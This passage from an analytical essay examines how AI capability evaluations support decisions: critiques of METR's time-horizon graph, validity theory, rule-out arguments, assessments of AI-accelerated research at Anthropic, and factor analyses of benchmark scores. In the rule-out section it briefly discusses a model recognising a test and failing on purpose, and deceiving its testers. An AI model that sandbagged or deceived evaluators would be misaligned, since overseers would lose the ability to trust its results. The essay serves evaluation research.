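With so few tasks, passing one or two more can change a model's horizon noticeably. METR had also published short descriptions of the tasks, so a developer could train a model on similar ones. It might do so without trying to inflate its results on the graph, because hacking and machine-learning skills are valuable.

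METR mainly answers, as it usually does, that models share most of these errors and the trend holds despite them. This answer addresses random error better than it addresses training aimed at these skills, which would help newer models most. Noise remains a problem even with the enlarged suite. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that METR's results would show Claude Mythos Preview to be significantly better than Opus 4.5, but couldn't predict a significant improvement over Opus 4.6 because the intervals are so wide.

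Some critics also think the method builds in exponential growth. On METR's tasks, o3 scored about 66% overall, GPT-5 about 70% and Opus 4.5 about 75%. The five-point rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon. One critic recovered the exponential trend from the overall percentages, using the same slope for every model and ignoring which tasks each model had passed.

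A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the trend doesn't depend on the choice of curve, since many others fit the data and give the same result. Another member of the team said that METR had deliberately built a suite with a very wide range of task lengths. He also said there was reason to expect exponential growth, because a harder task often breaks down into several tasks of the level below, so each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs.

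The critics are right that a horizon is a percentage converted into another unit. The conversion is informative if longer tasks are harder for models, and across the whole suite they are. But when a reader reran METR's analysis without the 66 tasks that take under a minute, the R² between task length and average success fell from 0.83 to about 0.5, though the slope barely changed. Length still matters among the tasks that now separate the best models, but it leaves about half of the variation in average success unexplained.

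Another criticism concerns the human times. Some are only researchers' estimates, and Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measured ones are little better. He calculates that METR had about three successful attempts per task. It recruited the engineers mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed. Witkin thinks this encouraged most of them to work slowly.

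He also cites a small experiment in which METR gave contractors real problems from its own code. The engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

METR did not comment for Witkin's article, but its paper addresses several of these points. Kwa and colleagues accept that a horizon fits the work of someone new to a project better than that of someone who knows it well. But leaving out failed attempts probably makes the times too short, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

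When METR applied its method to the people it had hired, and paid for up to eight hours per task, their horizon was only about an hour and a half, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* draws on the same weakness in METR's existing human results. Its author doesn't take the number in the title literally, and concludes that Claude had roughly caught up with those results, which isn't the same as catching up with well-motivated engineers.

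Witkin also objects to the choice of tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness" common in real work, such as a changing environment. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. METR replies that models improved at a similar rate on both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one. This supports using the graph to study the rate of progress, but not to judge what a model can do now. Even the messier half contains only tasks that a computer can grade.

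The most important disagreement is about that rate. Witkin denies that the errors affect all models equally. He traced 35 of the 46 families of longer tasks and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 were public without solutions. Newer models might have learned some of these answers, though a public solution doesn't prove a model memorised it. He also suspects that using specialists would reduce the completion times of long tasks much more than those of short ones, which would compress the scale and slow the measured growth.

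One piece of Witkin's own evidence suggests that growth could be faster than measured. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this adds five minutes to every task, removing it would halve a ten-minute task but shorten an eight-hour one by only 1%. Long tasks would then be longer relative to short ones, so measured growth would be faster. The existing data can't show which correction would be larger, so Witkin has good grounds for doubting the precision of the doubling time but much weaker grounds for thinking it too short.

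In the comments on the article in Transformer, a reader argued that the graph must contain some information and pointed out that METR had found similar trends in other fields. Witkin answered that "the proper update is zero". He said the other benchmarks have the same faults as METR's: many rely on guesses of how long tasks take humans, their tasks are unrealistic, and developers train for all of them. Uuk and colleagues also judged the cross-field study's construct validity insufficient as evidence of agency.

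"Zero" goes too far, and even Witkin allowed that the graph is decent evidence that models are getting better at software engineering. The strictest form of the task-set view also has trouble explaining why models tend to succeed on the same METR tasks as one another. If a score described only the tasks that produced it, success on some of them should do little to predict success on the rest. Shared training could explain part of the pattern, but so could a real ability that covers software and research tasks of this kind. The pattern doesn't show that this ability extends to earning money, deceiving people or evading detection, because METR's suite doesn't test them.

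A comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that METR's time horizon may at some point not be worth maintaining in its original form. Possible replacements include data from observing models in use and AI judges that estimate a task's difficulty. Many of these measures wouldn't be in human hours, so METR might be able to tell whether models were making people ten times as productive, but not whether the models' time horizon had passed 200 hours.

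## The view that a test is valid only for a stated decision

Witkin and METR disagree about how much the time-horizon graph can show, but the answer depends partly on how the graph is used. The wide interval for Claude Opus 4.5 hardly matters to a forecaster tracking growth since 2019, but it matters a great deal to a developer whose safeguards depend on which side of a threshold the model falls. Both are reading the same result from the same tasks, so calling the test "valid" or "invalid" wouldn't help either of them much.

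People who hold the decision-based view conclude that validity is a property of what someone infers from a score and how they use it. The practical advantage is that when tasks change, testers only have to show that the new suite supports the decision they face, such as whether to release a model with certain safeguards. They don't first have to settle whether the old and new suites measure the same "autonomy". The old suite may no longer support that decision, even if it did last year.

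### From a score to a decision

The idea is as old as construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The American psychologist Samuel Messick later built a general theory of validity around the same point. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), a paper on how researchers score machine-written text, follows him in treating each kind of validity as a way to gather evidence for an inference.

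*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, lists Messick's six aspects of validity. For a hacking suite, testers would ask whether the tasks cover real attacks (content), whether the tasks rest on a sound theory of hacking skill (substantive), and whether the score reflects how those skills fit together (structural). They would also check whether scores carry over to other tasks and settings (generalizability) and predict results outside the test (external). The sixth aspect, consequential, concerns the harm that using the score could do. If a low score leads a developer to drop a safeguard, the developer has to justify that use of the score as well as its accuracy.

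Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, treated validation as an argument in which each step needs its own support. The steps lead from a performance to a score, then to expected performance on similar tasks, then to performance outside the test, and finally to a decision. In the 2023 phishing task, for example, a judge might mark the run correctly, yet the agent might do worse against a different student. It might do well against many students in the test and still fail against a victim whose replies no overseer controls. Even if it succeeded there, someone would have to show why that success should delay a release. A developer who replaces the phishing task has to support the earlier steps again, even if the decision hasn't changed.

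Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) brought this tradition to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*. They sort claims by how far each goes beyond what the testers measured, and ask for more evidence the further a claim goes. The Stanford institute HAI condenses the framework for policymakers into three questions: what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

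Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to decide which patients need urgent care, and the vendor cites the model's high GPQA score. The score directly supports only the claim that the model can answer questions like these. Even this claim requires evidence that the questions cover the three sciences properly and that the model would do as well in another format.

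To extend the claim to patients, the vendor might argue that GPQA measures scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning brings medical reasoning with it, and that medical reasoning leads to correct diagnoses. Salaudeen and colleagues considered only the evidence in the original GPQA paper and found the first step unproven. The paper had not shown that the scores correlate with other measures of reasoning, or that they reflect more than memorised facts. The second step needs a theory of how scientific and medical reasoning relate, and AI researchers don't have one.

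The vendor could avoid both steps by showing that models with higher GPQA scores diagnose real cases more accurately. Salaudeen and colleagues call this criterion validity, and it would be enough for the hospital even if researchers never agreed on what GPQA measures. Here they side with Lissitz and Samuelsen, who thought Messick hid important differences between uses of tests by placing every kind of evidence under construct validity.

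Before the hospital decides, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that it set the largest risk it would accept, then identify where the evidence is weak and require more of it where mistakes would do more harm. Developers, medical experts and outside auditors should review the case together, and the hospital should publish its decision and reasons. It could go ahead, go ahead with safeguards and a date for re-evaluation, or wait for better evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues want independent replication for uses such as medical triage, so a hospital with only a GPQA score should wait, although the same score might be good enough for a puzzle game.

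People can use this procedure to find which evidence they lack, but not to decide how much is enough. Uuk and colleagues used the framework to audit loss-of-control studies, and most of the marks they gave were a non-committal "proceed with caution".

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) raises a deeper objection. It defends Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks, or webs of laws, against accounts that validate inferences one at a time, arguing that such accounts leave the meaning of the construct itself unexplained. This matters when models change. If GPQA scores predicted diagnostic accuracy for one generation of models, the hospital would have no reason to expect the same of the next unless it knew why the two went together. Heavy training on exam questions could break the connection. Salaudeen and colleagues agree that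 these networks are vital and that AI evaluation lacks them. Until someone supplies one, people who validate a test for one decision will have to keep checking that it still works.

### How failing a test can rule out a capability

Developers have most wanted to use dangerous-capability tests for a rule-out, the inference that a model can't carry out a harmful act. They choose an easier task that any model capable of the act could also do. If the model fails that task, it can't carry out the act. Testers who argue this way don't have to measure how capable the model is or stage anything close to a catastrophe, which is why the 2023 pilot used tasks easier than real replication.

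The argument assumes, among other things, that the testers got the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no principled way to know this, since more training or a better scaffold might turn a failure into a success. How good the elicitation must be depends on the threat. To rule out misuse, testers only have to get better performance from the model than attackers would. They can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose most of them if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. To rule out harm from a model acting on its own, testers would have to find every ability that the model itself might use.

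The task must also be easier than the harmful act for the model, not just for people. Human effort is an imperfect guide to this, as GPT-5's uneven results on METR tasks of similar length showed. The task must also be a necessary part of the act. An agent that can't open an email account may seem unable to spread on its own, but a human accomplice could open one for it. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails every component of an attack might still learn what it lacks from context during the attempt.

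Finally, the model must try, because a model that recognises a test might fail on purpose. Further training can sometimes reveal its real ability, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this requires examples of success to train on, and there are none for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A made-up calculation shows how much depends on these premises. Suppose that before the test there is a 20% chance that a model has the dangerous capability. With a good test, a capable model passes 95% of the time and an incapable one passes half the time. The chance that a model which fails is nevertheless capable is then:

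(0.20 × 0.05)/(0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 2.4%

The same formula gives the other entries below.

| Situation | Capable model passes | Incapable model passes | Chance of capability after a fail | Chance of capability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test | 95% | 50% | 2.4% | 32% |
| Poor elicitation | 60% | 30% | 12.5% | 33% |
| Nearly every model passes | 99% | 95% | 4.8% | 21% |

In the first row, a fail is strong evidence of safety, but a pass is only weak evidence of danger, because many harmless models can also do an easy task. Poor elicitation makes a fail much weaker evidence. Barnett and Thiergart hold that failing a test isn't, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. That is right when nobody has checked the premises, but a fail is stronger evidence when testers have worked hard on the test and have good reason to think the task is necessary.

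The last row describes a saturated test. A pass moves the estimate from 20% to 21%, so the testers have learned almost nothing. The model may be no more dangerous than they thought before the test, but they can no longer use the test to argue that it is safe.

Testers can replace the task with a harder one, as they have done for biology and hacking. But each harder task is closer to the real act, which narrows the gap between the first model that passes it and a model that could do the harm. Barnett and Thiergart explain that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often rely on this gap as a buffer in addition to the rule-out itself. The buffer can fail if the gap is so small that a developer crosses it between two rounds of tests. It can also fail if one improvement, such as a better scaffold, produces the precursor skill and the dangerous skill at the same time.

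The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, turns several of these premises into duties. Uuk and colleagues note that loss of control is one of the four systemic risks that signatories must assess. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, evaluations must be reproducible and have both internal and external validity. Signatories must also elicit capabilities at least as well as realistic attackers could, limit the risk that a model deceives its testers, and generally bring in independent evaluators.

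These are sensible demands, but a developer may not be able to meet them all, since Uuk and colleagues found that every loss-of-control study fell short on external validity. The AI Act also relies on scores in a more basic way. As Salaudeen and colleagues point out, Article 51 lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, which makes sense only if the benchmarks are related to risk.

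### Automated AI research after the tests

Decisions about automated AI research show what happens when a test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. A model that speeds up research could help build a better model, which would speed it up further, leaving developers less and less time to check each one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

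Anthropic can no longer argue that its models are nowhere near such a threshold because they fail at short research tasks, as a developer could have a few years ago. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company merged. Anthropic still believed that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident of this than before.

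The evidence for such a judgement is varied and hard to interpret. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, based on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. Much of this evidence was not public. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

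A rise in code output is hard to interpret because it fits very different accounts of how much AI speeds up coding. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold rise could mean for researchers. If coding and other research work depend heavily on each other, faster coding mostly frees up time for the other work. Coding would then have to be at least 23 times faster to explain the rise, and researchers' overall gain would be 2.75-fold. If coding can instead almost entirely replace the other work, researchers would spend nearly twice as much time coding and produce only 4.2 times as much code per hour. Research would not be eight times faster in either case.

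Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research AI performs. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that the scale runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI fully autonomous). By August, Claude was at AL4 on 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, it could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. The index describes who does the work, but a company could hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI without doubling its speed if the remaining tasks limited the overall pace. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risks.

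Staff reports are even harder to use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already doubted an earlier fourfold figure. It took the figure to mean that AI was worth as much as having every employee work four hours for each hour on the clock, which it considered very unlikely.

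### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published two reports on these questions. For the larger one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. The team also saw test results for unreleased models.

METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the earlier system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7.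 METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

The result also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

The decision here rests on recent acceleration, the part of a trend that is most distorted if the newest models suit the benchmarks unusually well. According to Infobae, METR accepts that the index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

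METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. This share matters because Anthropic's threshold, as Rodriguez describes it, concerns progress that AI causes. If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the rate to 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1), or 1.8 times, which is just below the threshold. The result would be 1.24 with METR's low figure of 1.3, and 2.6 with its high figure of 3. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, even if the 80% estimate is right.

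METR's other report, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models that Anthropic had as of 15 July. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent because a developer sets an early-warning threshold to be crossed before the danger arrives. They would be hard to reconcile if "dangerous" were treated as a single property of a model. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. After comparing her colleagues' work with Anthropic's policy, she thought the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

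### Whether anyone can check the judgement

Outsiders can't verify much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

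A critic of the decision-based view could fairly call this a step backwards. A reader could rerun METR's time-horizon analysis and challenge it, but outsiders can't do the same with the 80% estimate. The view's flexibility is attractive, but it also makes convenient conclusions easier to reach, since people can always find some evidence to support one.

The objection is sound, but it isn't a reason to go back to the old tests. A score that anyone can reproduce is of little use when every new model passes. The old rule-outs relied on judgements too, such as that a task was easier than the real act or that testers had tried hard enough, and a precise percentage made these easy to overlook. But the judgements now depend on evidence that only a few people have seen, which is a change for the worse.

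The developer controls the threshold as well as the evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. There may be good reasons for the update, but if a threshold changes between two reports, a company can find it uncrossed both times while having answered two different questions. Replacing the tasks in a suite causes the same problem. Validating a test for a decision helps with comparisons over time only if the decision stays the same.

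METR found the February argument inadequate and disagreed with Anthropic about the July models, which is some reassurance that outside reviewers don't simply approve what they see. But METR is one team, and its understanding of what might slow progress changed several times during the assessment as it received more detailed information. Anthropic could give a second team the same access and withhold METR's conclusions until that team had reached its own. If the two teams' estimates were far apart, outsiders would know that the figure of two depended heavily on who made the judgement.

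## Whether dangerous capabilities can be told apart from general ability

If all of a model's capabilities rose and fell together, developers who have to justify a test for each decision would have much less work, because even mathematics problems could stand in for hacking tasks. If models instead have many separate abilities, testers can't infer much about persuasion from a rising score on software tasks, and autonomy and persuasion each need their own tests. Researchers have tried to find out which is true by studying how models' scores on different tests correlate.

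### How factor analysis works

The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one cognitive test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence was responsible. Factor analysis explains such a pattern with a few unobserved quantities, called latent factors. With one factor, a model's score on a test is:

score = loading × ability + task-specific part + error

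A test's loading measures how strongly models' scores on that test depend on their ability. Analysts usually rescale the scores so that every test has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A loading of 0.9 then means that ability accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation between models on that test. If another test has a loading of 0.8, the two should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In practice, analysts estimate the loadings from the correlations. If one factor can't reproduce the correlations, they add another.

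Suppose a persuasion test had a loading of 0.3 on general ability. General ability would then account for 9% of the variation between models, so a developer who relied on mathematics scores would learn very little about persuasion. The other 91% would be task-specific variation and error. With only one persuasion test, nobody could tell how much of that 91% came from the ability to persuade and how much was peculiar to the test.

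Many studies use principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis but divides up all the variation in the scores, including measurement error. They report the share of that variation that the first component accounts for, and a high share suggests a single dominant ability.

### How shared progress can imitate a single ability

That share can be misleading when the models come from different years. Take six invented models from three generations, each with a score on two tests:

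| Generation | Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | Q | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | R | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | S | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | T | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | U | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, scores on the two tests correlate at 0.92, and the first principal component accounts for 96% of the variance. The correlation is high only because each generation scores 30 points higher than the last on both tests. Within each generation it is −1, because the model that does better on A always does worse on B. The overall correlation therefore doesn't show that both tests measure one ability, and choosing between two current models by their scores on test A would select the worse one on test B.

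The same distortion can affect real benchmarks. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But Epoch warns that correlations like these are higher when the models' release dates are widely spread, as they are in METR's data, which runs from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5.

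Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the common factor is due to time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed only how far each model scored above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

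The same adjustment would turn the correlation in the invented example from 0.92 to −1. In Krakauer's data all ten correlations stayed positive, so shared progress exaggerated the common factor but didn't create it. After removing the trend, some pairs of tests were still much more strongly correlated than others. Competition mathematics and graduate science correlated at 0.86, and school mathematics and coding at 0.90, but school mathematics and graduate science correlated at only 0.47.

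Krakauer goes further and argues that the general factor is splitting into more than one. On four of the benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. The last group includes models trained to reason at length before answering. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. One unusual model could produce most of the drop.

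Another of his arguments for specialised abilities under the general one is weaker than it looks. After he subtracted the first component from all five benchmarks, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weight in that component, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities with equal variance that always sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The negative average therefore comes mostly from the subtraction, and the groupings that appear after the date adjustment are better evidence of specialised abilities.

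### Whether the common factor is just model size

Two models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size, and larger models tend to do better on nearly everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) suspected that what earlier researchers had called general ability was largely a stand-in for size. He analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard on 19 kinds of puzzle from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them.

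An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzles shared. Larger models tended to score higher on that factor (R² = 0.47). Kearns then built what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size influences several capabilities, and these influence the scores through an S-shaped curve, with a separate error term for each kind of puzzle. This model replaced the dominant factor with three sizeable ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. He links them roughly to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning and intuition about meaning, and to tracking a situation over many steps.

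Kearns's own comparison doesn't support his conclusion that the single general factor was an illusion produced by size. When he kept the S-shaped curve but left size out, the split was almost the same as with size included, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. All three new factors also still rise with size. We also can't tell from the percentages how many abilities there are, because analysts can "rotate" the factors, which redistributes the shared variance among them without changing how well they fit the data.

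A simpler calculation in the same thesis is more informative. Kearns predicted each puzzle score from model size alone, then correlated the parts of the scores that size did not predict. The average rank correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of what the puzzles have in common but leaves much of it unexplained.

He also tested whether his set of capabilities could predict scores on a kind of puzzle he had held back. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one kind of puzzle. The sample is probably less varied than its size suggests. When Ilić and Gignac studied an earlier version of the leaderboard, they cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Every puzzle was also multiple-choice, so some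 of the remaining correlation could come from the shared format, which Desai and colleagues found to matter more than a shared concept.

### When two tests of the same question disagree

Earlier studies found very different numbers of factors. Zhu (2026) recounts in *One Capability or Many?* that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models, Ilić and Gignac found a dominant general factor in 591, and Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in 60. The number depends partly on the rule for when to stop adding factors, so Zhu chose a rule and several pass marks in advance and added a test of prediction.

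The scores came from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. Of 548 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings), 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Four of these benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure anything that the academic benchmarks don't.

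In a three-factor analysis, the first, general factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505), and adjusting for date lowered its share to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change, from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, is too wide to show how much of the general factor is due to time.

To decide how many factors were real, Zhu compared the data with a same-sized table of random numbers. A second factor in the random data could account for 1.57 times the variance of a single benchmark, but the second factor in the real data accounted for only 0.91 times. Zhu therefore kept one factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

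The predictive test had a different result. Zhu held back each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the held-back scores, and the three factors explained 81%. This gain is small but statistically clear, so the benchmarks contain information that a single number loses. However, the gain appeared only with linear prediction methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees, which fitted worse overall. It was also slightly larger for the eight non-economic benchmarks, so the extra information wasn't specifically economic.

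Zhu's two results are compatible, since a second ability can be useful for prediction and still be too weak to pass the rule. This matters for dangerous capabilities because a separate ability generally has to affect several tests to show up as a factor under this rule. If one of the twelve benchmarks had been a persuasion test unrelated to the other eleven, it would have produced a factor worth about one unit, well below the 1.57 cut-off, and the rule would still have kept a single factor. An analyst could spot the odd test out from the loadings, but not from the number of factors alone.

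### One deep ability, or many trained together

Even a strong common factor has two possible explanations, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the explanations "deep" and "contingent". Under the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. Under the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each, but they work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

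Epoch ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind its capabilities index, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, much less than in Krakauer's data. One reason may be that Epoch's benchmarks are more varied and include answering questions about videos, operating a desktop computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio. Epoch also estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which makes the exact share less reliable.

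The next component was only borderline significant, but it was easy to interpret. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks with tools and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Epoch takes this as modest evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and, without similar investment in advanced mathematics, its models were not exceptional at it.

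If the link between general ability and a dangerous capability is contingent, meaning that it depends on how developers train their models, a general index can predict the capability for years and then stop. One developer could remove virology papers from the training data, and its next model might improve at everything except biology. Another might train heavily on hacking because customers will pay for security work. Neither change would necessarily show up in a general score. If the link is deep, meaning that the capability comes largely from general reasoning, these choices would matter less, because a model could reason its way to some of what its training left out.

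Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has been trained on, then checking whether its scores still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks to see whether horizons are similar when the tasks aren't about software. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in mathematics competitions, science questions and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These figures cover models available up to about March 2025, and the gap may have changed a good deal since. Kwa repeated the figures in his January note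 for METR, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

A gap this large is consistent with there being one ability. Horizons for visual computer use were growing at a similar rate to the others, and a 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years if horizons double every four months. Models could rank in the same order in both domains even if an hour of visual computer use is much harder for them than an hour of mathematics. But the gap does show that a horizon measured in one domain can't be assumed to hold in another, so a developer can't use a horizon of several hours on software tasks to estimate how long a fraud or hacking campaign the model could manage.

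Some of the gap may also come from one narrow weakness. On OSWorld, one of the visual benchmarks, more than 75% of the failures its developers examined involved clicking in the wrong place. If an AI developer fixed that, the horizon could jump without any comparable gain in planning or reasoning. METR doubts that this explains the low scores on another benchmark, WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying text.

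Growth rates differed more widely. Horizons on practice AIME mathematics questions doubled about every three months, while those for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. Tesla's software is a separate system, though, so its slow rate doesn't show that one model's abilities are improving at different rates.

The data are rough in other ways. Many benchmarks had no human times, so METR estimated them. For one set of mathematics problems, Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed the same slope as on its own tasks, which can produce large errors.

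In some domains, length hardly affected success. On a benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 82% right for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 minutes to an hour, so METR didn't think a time horizon was meaningful there. METR also reports no significant correlation between o1's success and a job's price on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices, even though price should be a decent guide to how many hours an engineer would need. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know why.

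Prices may depend on how urgent a job is or how much the client can afford. Whatever the reason, the result is a bigger problem for METR's scale, which uses human effort as a guide to difficulty, than for Epoch's, which doesn't. Human effort should be a reliable guide for the kind of work SWE-Lancer covers.

### The tests missing from these studies

Krakauer, Kearns and Zhu didn't include any tests designed to measure dangerous capabilities, and Kearns says that BIG-Bench Hard doesn't assess safety. Ho and colleagues' pool barely covered these capabilities. METR listed two dangerous-capability benchmarks, CVE-Bench for hacking and ProtocolQA for laboratory protocols, but only as ideas for future work.

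The evidence is most relevant to one kind of autonomy, the ability to finish long software jobs. Two of Zhu's twelve benchmarks, both versions of Terminal-Bench, test this kind of work in a command line, and their scores mostly rise and fall with scores on the other benchmarks. A tester who replaced one such suite with another would probably still be measuring much the same thing. There is much less evidence about the ability to survive and spread without human help, and less still about persuasion or hands-on biology.

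A general score may predict well and still be too imprecise for a safety decision. Zhu's three-factor method had a typical error of 0.43 standard deviations on the economic benchmarks. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but two models with the same predicted score could easily fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Zhu also kept the other economic benchmarks among the predictors, so the error might be larger for a capability such as persuasion, which would have no similar test in the pool.

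## Whether scores stay comparable when the tasks are replaced

Two suites of software tasks can measure much the same ability and still give the same model different scores. This is a problem for a developer who has set a threshold at a certain score, or a forecaster who has tracked growth in scores over several years. The best public evidence on how much scores change comes from January 2026, when METR replaced the suite behind its time horizons with a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, and ran some of the same models on both.

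### What changed in Time Horizon 1.1

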